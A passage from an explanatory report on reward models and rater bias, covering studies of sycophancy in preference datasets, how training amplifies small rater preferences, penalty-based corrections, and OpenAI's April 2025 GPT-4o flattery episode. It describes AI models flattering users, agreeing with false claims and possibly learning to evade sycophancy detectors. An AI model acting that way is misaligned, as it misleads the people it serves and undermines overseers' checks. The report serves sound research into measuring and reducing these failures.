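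The most direct test is a set of pairs in which experts have confirmed every criticism and the two reviews match in tone, length and suggestions. If the weight is still clearly negative, that is good evidence that raters dislike criticism, though perhaps not all of them. If four of the 13 students had a weight of −3 on criticism and the other nine had a weight of +1, the average would be −0.23, close to the published figure, even though most students liked criticism. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that averages can hide such differences and that a model trained on them may serve some groups badly. Fitting separate weights for each rater would reveal the split, but there were only about ten votes per student, too few to estimate nine weights.

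Another approach is to ask raters about the features. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had people choose between two mushrooms and also say which colour, size or other feature they preferred. In a second version, people also described the features that had influenced their choice. The researchers assumed that any feature people left out was irrelevant, and created more training pairs by swapping its values while keeping the same winner. This version produced more accurate rewards from the same number of comparisons, especially when only a few features mattered.

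Peng and colleagues tried this with 36 people, 12 for each way of asking. Those who answered only the feature-by-feature questions took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences than those who just chose a mushroom. The researchers found no significant increase in time or difficulty for people who also gave descriptions, although with groups of 12 they could easily have missed one. A more important limitation is that the researchers gave participants a formula for how tasty each mushroom was and trained them to use it, so participants weren't reporting their own tastes. The study therefore shows that people can communicate weights they have been told, which is easier than working out why they preferred one review to another.

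Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 written explanations that people gave for their choices with the features that their method had found in each pair. An explanation matched at least one of the four active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. So the explanations contain real information, but many do not match the features identified by statistical analysis. Some preferences may also have no separate parts. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounciness.

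Asking raters about features still helps find confounds. If raters keep voting against the more critical review but say they prefer its criticism, the designer should look for something else they dislike about it. If they say they want less criticism, and their votes on the matched pairs show the same preference, there is little reason to doubt that preference.

### A sound judgement that the criticism was bad

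Raters can also prefer less critical reviews because they apply the same standard as the reviewing guidelines, that reviewers should point out flaws that exist and matter. If most complaints in a sample are generic or mistaken, a careful rater should prefer the reviews with fewer of them. The resulting negative weight on criticism accurately summarizes the sample, but training on it would penalize valid criticism too.

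With the values used earlier, criticism that is correct half the time is worth 5 × 0.5 − 3 = −0.5 per unit. If a better model is correct 80% of the time, its criticism is worth +1. The raters' preferences are the same, but a weight fitted to the old reviews would penalise criticism they would now welcome. This is a particular risk when the votes come from weak systems and the reward then trains a stronger one. If the model's criticism is still mostly wrong, forcing the weight to be positive causes the opposite problem, because it rewards the model for adding bad complaints.

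The test compares raters' votes on pairs where experts confirmed the criticisms with their votes on pairs where experts rejected them. Raters with sound judgement penalise only the rejected criticisms, while raters who dislike criticism in general penalise both kinds. The test for a faulty feature uses the same expert labels. Sound judgement and a faulty feature often occur together, because raters notice which criticisms are wrong but the feature records only how many there are.

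### Which explanations leave a conflict

Reducing sampling error takes more votes or more informative pairs. If the problem is confounding, a better model can separate the two traits, provided someone recorded the confounder and it sometimes varied independently. Otherwise, the designer needs new pairs that separate them. A faulty feature also requires a better model, and the existing votes may be enough to fit it. If the raters were right that the criticism was bad, they already agree with the guideline, but the designer still needs either a feature that reflects correctness or votes on better reviews.

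If raters really dislike correct, relevant criticism, their preference conflicts with the guideline, and no amount of data or modelling will remove the conflict. Asking raters to apply the guideline, instead of asking what they prefer, can hide the conflict. They may apply it faithfully and still prefer the gentler review for themselves, so a designer who collects only their guideline judgments has decided that those judgments count for more than their preferences.

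One experiment could separate most of these explanations. The designer would create pairs of reviews that differ mainly in how much they criticise. Experts would judge the additional criticism correct in half of the pairs and incorrect in the other half. Half of the raters would choose the review they preferred overall, and the rest would apply a detailed guideline. If the reviews in each pair differed by 0.3 in their share of critical sentences, about 350 votes in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a weight of −1. The total of 1,400 votes is ten times as many as the students cast. A negative weight on correct criticism among raters who chose by overall preference would point to a real dislike. If the negative weight disappeared among those who applied the guideline, the raters could recognise good criticism but still not want it.

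## Evidence that raters mark down criticism and disagreement

Thirteen students cast too few votes to show whether they disliked criticism, but public preference datasets contain far more. Analyses of those votes can support the claim that raters vote against outputs that criticise or disagree. Showing that raters are mistaken to do so requires evidence other than votes of which output was better, such as whether a correction was true or what people did after taking the advice.

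Three datasets come up repeatedly. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 pairs of replies from an AI assistant, and Anthropic had crowdworkers choose between the two replies in each pair. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, has visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers from one model, which had instructions to make the answers reflect diverse values.

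### Optimism, criticism and refusal

In Community Alignment, the automated search by Movva and colleagues found a trait similar to the one in the peer-review votes. Optimistic framing that left out critique was associated with a win rate 12 points higher, with length held constant. This is the difference in the first answer's win rate between pairs where it has the trait and pairs where the second answer does, so the optimistic answer wins about 56% of the time.

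The method finds a different list of traits in each dataset, so Movva and colleagues chose a dozen general traits to compare across datasets. They had a language model judge which response in a pair showed more of each trait, for 10,000 pairs per dataset. One trait was a critical stance that emphasises harms and negative consequences. Raters in Community Alignment voted against it, but users of the discussion site Reddit voted for it, so not all raters share the dislike of criticism. Reddit users also liked jokes and informality, which the HH-RLHF raters disliked.

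The 31-point penalty for refusing a request was the largest effect in Chatbot Arena, and means the refusing answer won only about a third of the time. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this trait was strongest, they found that one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content. The voters had asked for that content, so they had an obvious reason to prefer the model that supplied it. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. A refusal doesn't criticize users' work or beliefs, even if it is unwelcome, so the penalty is weak evidence of how raters treat a critical review.

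Another result from Community Alignment shows that such figures can mislead. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues examined the examples and concluded that the prompts were unrelated to sustainability, so the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. The same could be true of criticism if the more critical answers tended to raise problems that did not matter to the person asking.

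Tone also complicates the evidence, because critical answers usually sound less positive. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 label the HH-RLHF dialogues for 19 traits, then regressed an open-source reward model's scores on those labels. Harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, as intended. Positive sentiment and eloquence also raised the score, although neither was a goal of the training. But an earlier version of the reward model, trained only on other datasets, gave eloquence a bonus of 1.40 points, and training on HH-RLHF reduced it to 0.81. A developer who finds that a reward model favours eloquent, positive text therefore can't assume that the latest group of raters caused it.

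### Agreement with the user

Criticising something is different from disagreeing with the person who asked about it. If a user already thinks a business plan is hopeless, criticising the plan means agreeing with the user. Research on sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering people when correction or qualification is called for, deals mostly with disagreement.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They sampled 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features. Each feature got a value of +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response had more of it. A logistic regression on these values correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

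Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the strongest. The effects were modest, with no feature changing a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, other things equal. Raters also favored truthful responses.

The feature combines beliefs, which can be false, with preferences, which an assistant usually should respect, so it can't settle whether the raters were rewarding sycophancy. For example, someone who asks for a vegetarian recipe and votes for the answer without meat is rewarding the answer that matches their preference. Sharma and colleagues had separate features for what users stated and what they implied, but the two estimates were hard to tell apart, so they reported only the combined effect.

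Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of the three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. A language model labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and scored each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The model matched about 92% of human judgments on two sets of examples.

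The table gives the main results. A gap is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
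| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Part of this preference is reasonable because many of the users' claims were true, and the better response to a true claim, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, will normally agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter.

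The invalid moral claims are a harder test, since a good response would usually challenge them. Raters in HH-RLHF favoured agreement much less for these than for valid factual claims, as expected if they could tell the two apart. Arena voters favoured agreement more for the invalid moral claims, by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment the gap was slightly negative.

That last figure is weak evidence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported every slice with more than 100 comparisons. If half the comparisons are ties, a gap based on only 100 has a standard error of about 7 points, so −2.3 could easily be chance. A gap of +23.4 probably isn't, but it is among the largest of many noisy estimates, which tend to be too high. Community Alignment's raters also did not resist every false claim. Among its annotators in the United States, the gap was +10.1 on invalid factual claims and −14.2 on contested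 claims that users made about themselves.

The near-zero overall gap in Community Alignment is compatible with the finding by Movva and colleagues that its raters preferred optimism, because the two groups studied different parts of the dataset and measured different things. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues excluded conversations without claims. The raters may have disliked negative framing without minding contradiction much. For example, an annotator who asks for ideas for a community garden may vote against an answer that dwells on the obstacles, even though neither answer disagrees with anything the annotator said. The result about framing is probably more relevant to a reward on peer reviews, because a review criticises a paper that somebody other than the rater wrote.

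### How the rating protocol could change the result

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the gaps differ partly because the datasets come from different people making different judgments. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write the prompts themselves and may vote for whichever answer they like. If a visitor unfairly accuses a friend and one of the two models objects, voting for that model means siding against what the visitor just wrote. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were asked to choose the more helpful response as if they had made the request. Annotators for Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values, which may have led them to judge the answers more by their values than by personal liking.

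Arena visitors write their own prompts, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Community Alignment's annotators also started their own conversations. Those annotators, however, were taking part in a study of diverse values, while an Arena visitor may just want an answer.

The pairs of answers also differed. Arena's two responses usually come from different models, so agreeableness may again be confounded with model quality. If weaker models tend to object clumsily, voters will seem to favour agreement when they are choosing better answers. Community Alignment's four answers come from one model, which removes most differences in quality but leaves little variation in agreeableness. In 70% of its comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable, so those votes could not be used to measure a preference for or against agreement. Language does not seem to explain the small gap, which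 was +0.7 when Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept only the English conversations.

The mix of users also matters. The grader labelled each user's apparent openness to disagreement, from low (signalling a wish for validation or treating the matter as settled) to high (inviting critique). Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users with low openness. For valid claims there, the gap was +21.8 when openness was low and +13.4 when it was high. For invalid claims from users with high openness, it was −3.5, so voters leaned slightly towards the more challenging response. That last figure could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is what one would expect if people who ask for reassurance reward it and people who ask for criticism are more willing to accept it.

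Raters did not consistently become more careful when more was at stake. In HH-RLHF, the gap fell from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes ones, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. One possible reason is that Arena voters had a personal interest in the high-stakes claims, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were playing a role.

All of this is an interpretation, because the datasets differ in many ways and nobody randomly assigned raters to protocols. A direct test would show the same pairs of responses to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers. Half of each group would choose the response they liked, and the other half would choose the response that would serve the user best. If only the people who wrote the prompts favoured unwarranted agreement, a developer could reduce the problem by hiring other raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using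 more representative groups of raters and reweighting the data so that agreeing responses are not preferred mainly in cases where correction is needed.

### Mistakes about facts

Judging whether raters are wrong to choose agreement is easiest when the user has said something false. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions from sources that included TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, and a podcast about health and dieting. For each misconception, a model wrote one response that corrected the user and explained the mistake, and another that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing response as convincing as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

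Five crowdworkers without internet access then compared each pair. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, those that the AI model Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. A well-written falsehood probably fooled the workers who chose the agreeing response, since they weren't experts and couldn't look anything up. They were not defending their own beliefs, because the misconception belonged to a fictional user.

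Raters vote for the agreeing response both when they dislike disagreement and when they fail to recognise a correct objection, but the two causes call for different remedies. Using better-informed raters, or giving raters search engines, would reduce the errors that come from ignorance. It might not change the votes of raters who know that the objection is correct and still find it unpleasant.

Sharma and colleagues also scored such responses with the reward model used to train Claude 2. When the correction gave no explanation, the reward model scored the convincing falsehood higher for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction explained the mistake, the correction usually scored higher, though for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. No humans voted in this comparison, and the reward model had been trained on some AI judgments as well as human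 ones. Still, the result suggests that a bare "that's wrong" may lose for reasons that have little to do with disagreement. A fair test of whether raters accept criticism should use criticism that includes an explanation.

Data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide another check. Their grader flagged two opposite errors: agreeing with a claim that called for a challenge, and strongly challenging a valid claim. For each error, the table shows how often raters chose the response that made it when the other response did not, calculated from the published frequencies.

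| Response that raters chose | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The one that wrongly agreed | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| The one that wrongly challenged | 41% | 26% | 39% |

In the first two datasets, raters somewhat favoured unwarranted agreement. In all three they disfavoured unwarranted challenges, most clearly in Chatbot Arena, where a response that wrongly challenged a valid claim lost about three times out of four. Raters judging only by validity would reject both errors, but these raters consistently rejected only unwarranted challenges, which they were right to do.

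Wrongful challenges were uncommon, and the two responses differed on them in 14% of HH-RLHF's comparisons, 9% of Arena's and 3% of Community Alignment's. The labels also came from a language model, which may systematically misjudge which claims deserve a challenge. The researchers repeated their main analysis with two other graders and found results in the same overall direction.

### Choices that contradict a list of principles

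For most outputs there is no simple fact to check, so some researchers compare raters' choices with written principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up principles for a chatbot with input from users. These include being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. For each pair of responses, the researchers used GPT-4o to label which one better fitted each principle, or neither.

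They then sorted the pairs into three groups. The principles were in conflict if at least one favoured each response, indifferent if none favoured either, and in consensus if at least one favoured one response and none favoured the other. Where there was a consensus, raters contradicted it in 28.9% of cases in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. The rate again depended on what raters were asked. In PKU-SafeRLHF, separate judgments of helpfulness contradicted the consensus in 20.0% of cases, and judgments of safety in 14.0%.

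Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but there are several reasons not to treat them all as mistakes:

- The principles were not the raters' instructions. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers rely on their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful, so someone who contradicted the list was not disobeying it.
- "Consensus" may mean very little agreement. If one principle slightly favours a response and the other 20 are silent, the pair counts as a consensus.
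- GPT-4o may have misjudged which response fitted a principle. On the HH-RLHF pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted the consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6% of the time, even though both could decline to choose. GPT-4o contradicted it less than 1% of the time, as one would expect of a model compared with its own judgments.
- The human datasets record a preference for one response, even where the rater may have seen little difference. If raters guessed at random on 58% of the consensus pairs and followed the principles on the rest, they would contradict the consensus 29% of the time.

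Revel and colleagues found something similar when they compared human choices in HH-RLHF with a simpler standard, GPT-4's judgments of which response was more helpful or harmless. In the 18% of pairs where the reward model disagreed with the raters both before and after training on the dataset, GPT-4 agreed with the raters only 34% of the time. They attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous or noisy entries. GPT-4 and the reward model could share a mistake, so the result does not prove that the raters were wrong.

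The figures from Buyl and colleagues also don't show whether raters who contradicted the principles chose replies that were too gentle or too harsh. The best clue is what raters did when the principles conflicted. In HH-RLHF, they sided most often with responses that rejected conspiracy theories, avoided racism and sexism, or rejected cruelty, and gave the lowest priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. Rejecting a conspiracy theory will often mean contradicting a user who believes it, so these raters evidently accepted some kinds of disagreement. However, they were judging which response was less harmful, and might have chosen differently if asked which one they liked.

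### What agreeable advice did to people

Advice can also be judged by its effects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, that measured both how people rated agreeable advice and how it affected them.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four interpersonal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set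 to be either affirming or not.

| Effect of the affirming reply | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment (real conflicts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply, on a 7-point scale | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the affirming one. Participants also trusted the affirming model more and were more inclined to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", although it only affirmed their side.

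The preference was real but modest. Each participant rated only one model, so there were no pairwise votes, but the confidence interval allows a rough estimate of how often the affirming model would be rated higher. In the third experiment, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If they were roughly normally distributed, a random rating of the affirming model would exceed one of the other model about 59% of the time. The more agreeable response won a similar share of untied pairs in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the comparison is loose because agreement was warranted in many of those pairs.

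The second experiment tested whether the supposed source of the reply mattered. Participants read the same text but were told that either a person or an AI system had written it. They rated the reply higher when they thought it came from a person, but affirmation affected their judgment of the conflict about equally in both cases. In the first experiment, a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to participants' judgment of the conflict, which suggests that the content of the reply mattered more than its tone.

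These experiments are the best evidence here that favouring agreement can be a mistake, but that conclusion depends on what counts as a good outcome. The first two used a Reddit community's verdicts as the standard, and those verdicts may reflect the community's own norms. Cheng and colleagues checked their choice of baseline against crowdworkers' judgments. In the third, nobody established who had been at fault. Cheng and colleagues explain in the 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts so that participants' views could shift in either direction. Some of those participants were presumably in the right, so an affirming reply may have been accurate for them, and becoming more willing to apologise may not have been an improvement.

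The replies were also all either affirming or disapproving. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The results therefore do not show whether participants were rewarding affirmation or punishing disapproval. The difference matters to a designer because, if participants were punishing disapproval, a reply that helps them see the other person's side without condemning them might score well and do more good. An exploratory analysis makes this plausible, since the affirming replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective.

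Finally, the outcomes were mostly intentions that participants reported right after reading the advice. Nobody followed up to see whether participants apologised or whether the relationship recovered. Participants also rated the advice before they could learn how it worked out, as nearly all raters of AI outputs do. Someone who took the affirming advice and lost a friend over it might have rated it very differently a month later.

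## How training enlarges a small rater bias

Raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena only slightly preferred the more agreeable response, but training can enlarge such a preference considerably. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. They studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false claim, but their main theorem applies to any trait of a response, including criticism.

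### When a trait becomes more common

The theorem concerns the idealised policy, which reweights the starting model's responses by e^(r/β). Write k for 1/β and call it the optimisation strength, so that a weaker penalty on departing from the starting model means a larger k. Let g be 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for any other response. Then, for a given prompt,

change in the trait's share = Cov(g, e^(kr)) / average of e^(kr),

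where the covariance and the average are both over the starting model's responses. The denominator is always positive. So training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait covaries with the weight e^(kr), meaning that responses with the trait have a higher average weight than responses without it.

A trait that raters don't care about can still become more common if it accompanies something the reward favours, as praise may have done in REMOR-H's reviews.

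Suppose 30% of a model's responses to some prompt agree with a false claim, and agreement earns 0.2 more reward than correction. At strength 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.2, or 1.22, which raises the share to 34%. At strength 10, it multiplies them by e^2, or 7.4, which raises the share to 76%. The table also shows a model that starts by agreeing 1% of the time.

| Optimisation strength | Share agreeing, from 30% | Share agreeing, from 1% |
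| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 20 | 96% | 36% |

In a Bradley-Terry model, a reward lead of 0.2 for agreement means raters prefer it at odds of 1.22 to 1, or 55% of the time. Training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by the raters' odds at strength 1, and by the raters' odds to the tenth power at strength 10.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident in its own knowledge can drift only a little, because the change is proportional to the product of the two starting shares. The change is small in percentage points, but a rise from 1% to 6.9% still means about seven times as many false answers.

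The example assumes that all agreeing responses earn one reward and all corrections earn another. If rewards vary within each group, a few responses with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose one correction in a hundred earns 1 instead of 0, while agreement still earns 0.2. At strength 1, agreement rises to 34%. At strength 10, it falls to 1.4%, because the rare excellent correction now has a weight of about 22,000. A rare, very persuasive falsehood could raise agreement in the same way. Real training may never find such responses, since it can only reinforce what the model produces.

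### From votes to a reward gap

The theorem takes the reward as given, so Shapira and colleagues next asked when raters' votes produce a reward that favours agreement. This depends only on mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The relevant quantity is the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response, averaged over these pairs. If a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the votes, this quantity equals the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction.

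Correction can earn a higher average reward even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, 90% of agreeing responses might be plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are blatantly false and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all mixed pairs, but its average log-odds, and therefore its average reward advantage, are −0.09, because the blatantly false responses have such low odds of winning.

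This average determines the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. In the same example, if all corrections earn the same reward, training at strength 1 raises agreement from 30% to 37%. The training nearly eliminates the blatant falsehoods but makes the plausible ones more common. A designer who checked only the average reward gap would expect the model to become less sycophantic.

When no Bradley-Terry model fits the votes, the reward is still guaranteed to favour agreement if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the model's error. The guarantee is weak for small biases. If the probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points is enough to remove it for a bias of 0.2.

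Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this rater bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt.

### Measuring the gap and its effects

Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user disputed the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. The researchers then scored all 128 using public reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

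Agreement earned a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so these reward models did not generally prefer falsehoods. The larger reward models did no better than the smaller ones. Style may also explain part of the measured gaps. The researchers instructed the model to support the user in the agreeing responses, which could have made those responses more encouraging as well as less accurate, and they did not control for length or sentiment.

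They then tested whether the gaps predicted behaviour under best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. This result was largely expected because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses, although the responses came from a different language model. They also found that a model became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. This finding is more relevant to training, but it is only one comparison.

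Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how a bias grew during training, using a language model as the judge instead of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of a three-billion-parameter model with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that emphasised its opposite. The table shows how much more often the first copy agreed when it should not have than the second.

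| Training step | Average gap in inappropriate agreement |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The gap was still growing when training stopped, as the theory would suggest, but it was far smaller than the changes in the worked example. Emphasising the value added only about two percentage points to the neutral judge's rate of 38%. The researchers had also searched for values that would show the effect, and randomly chosen values raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others.

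### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that prevents the increase and otherwise changes as little as possible. Consider every policy that agrees with false claims no more often than the starting model does. Of these, they select the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a designer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of each response that agrees with a false claim:

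penalty = max(0, (1/k) × ln(m₁ / m₀)),

where m₁ is the average weight e^(kr) among agreeing responses and m₀ is the average among corrections. In the example with equal rewards, the penalty is 0.2 at any strength, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreement and keeps its share at 30%. The penalty leaves the raters' preferences among corrections, and among agreeing responses, as they were.

The correction stops sycophancy from rising but does not remove what was already there, so the model in the example still endorses the false claim 30% of the time. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. This keeps average sycophancy from rising, but sycophancy can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

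The most demanding assumption is that the designer knows which claims are false. Suppose a user is right, the model agrees 90% of the time, and the reward is neutral. If the system mistakes the user's claim for a false one and applies a penalty of 0.2 at strength 10, agreement falls to 55%. Many claims, such as contested moral ones, also can't be checked as true or false. Even the factual benchmark in the experiments included a prompt that asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. A designer who could reliably identify false claims could also reward accuracy directly.

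The designer also needs a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often only imply their views, that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality, and that a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not train a model with their penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty would weaken a model's other abilities.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a rougher version. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect sycophancy in a reward model, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. They then asked for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. A sycophantic model gives more positive feedback on poems the user likes. With best-of-N sampling, this difference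 grew under the ordinary reward as N increased to 32, but shrank under the corrected reward.

This test only requires that feedback not depend on the user's opinion, so nobody has to identify false claims or decide whether the poem is good. A designer could test peer review the same way, by checking whether a review becomes gentler when the author sounds proud of the paper. But Papadatos and Freedman caution that probes can be brittle, and they tested only selection among finished responses, which gives a model no chance to learn to evade the probe.

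### Sycophancy from data that looks neutral

A rise in sycophancy after training does not prove that raters favoured it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open language model with published training data. When a user objected to the model's correct answer to a factual question, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimization and 32% of the time afterwards.

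The preference data did not favor agreement. The chosen and rejected responses each agreed with a stance in the prompt about 6% of the time. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. The cause was which models had written the responses. In about half of the data, a large model had written every chosen response and a small model every rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user's objection. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%.

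The covariance theorem still applies, since the trained model behaves as if some reward favoured giving in. But that reward did not come from raters voting for agreement, and an audit of the labels would have missed the problem. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help.

Penalising agreement in individual responses may fail here too. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that adjusting the reward example by example did no better on the OLMo data than training less. But penalising the model for basing its preference between two responses on an internal direction associated with sycophancy kept sycophancy at its starting level and preserved the other gains from training.

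### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model flattered them extravagantly. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

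OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

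This could happen when the reward is a weighted sum of two signals. In an invented example, the primary signal scores agreement at −0.1 and user ratings score it at +0.2. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the net reward for agreement is −0.04, and training reduces agreement. At 60%, the net reward is +0.02, and training increases agreement, although neither signal has changed. The numbers are invented because OpenAI published neither its weights nor an experiment that removed only the user ratings. It wrote only that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift.

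Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI's teams examined the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This supports the view that ratings mattered, but it does not establish how much of the change they caused.

User preferences also influenced the decision to release the model. In tests on a small share of users, people preferred the new version and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that it felt off, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI followed the users' preference and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Tests of user preference were unlikely to catch a fault that users at least initially liked. The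 version OpenAI restored was also a flawed baseline, because it was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described as too sycophantic.

OpenAI later scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy during training and made the score part of the reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The two models differed in many other ways, so the new signal may not explain the whole drop.

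## Sign constraints and relabelled data

Training can enlarge even a small negative weight on criticism, so a designer who objects to the weight has reason to remove it before training starts. The most direct way is a sign constraint, a rule that a feature's weight may not be negative (or, for a trait such as rudeness, may not be positive). The designer then chooses, from the weights that obey the rule, those that best predict the raters' choices. The constraint changes the result only if the unconstrained best fit would give criticism a negative weight. In that case the constraint is said to bind, and the weight becomes exactly zero.

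### Why a binding constraint gives zero

The loss in a logistic regression is convex, with a single lowest point. If criticism has a negative weight at that point, then a straight line to it from any set of weights where criticism's weight is positive crosses a point where that weight is zero. The loss falls all along the line, so the crossing point fits the votes better than the starting point. It also obeys the constraint, so no positive weight can be the best one allowed.

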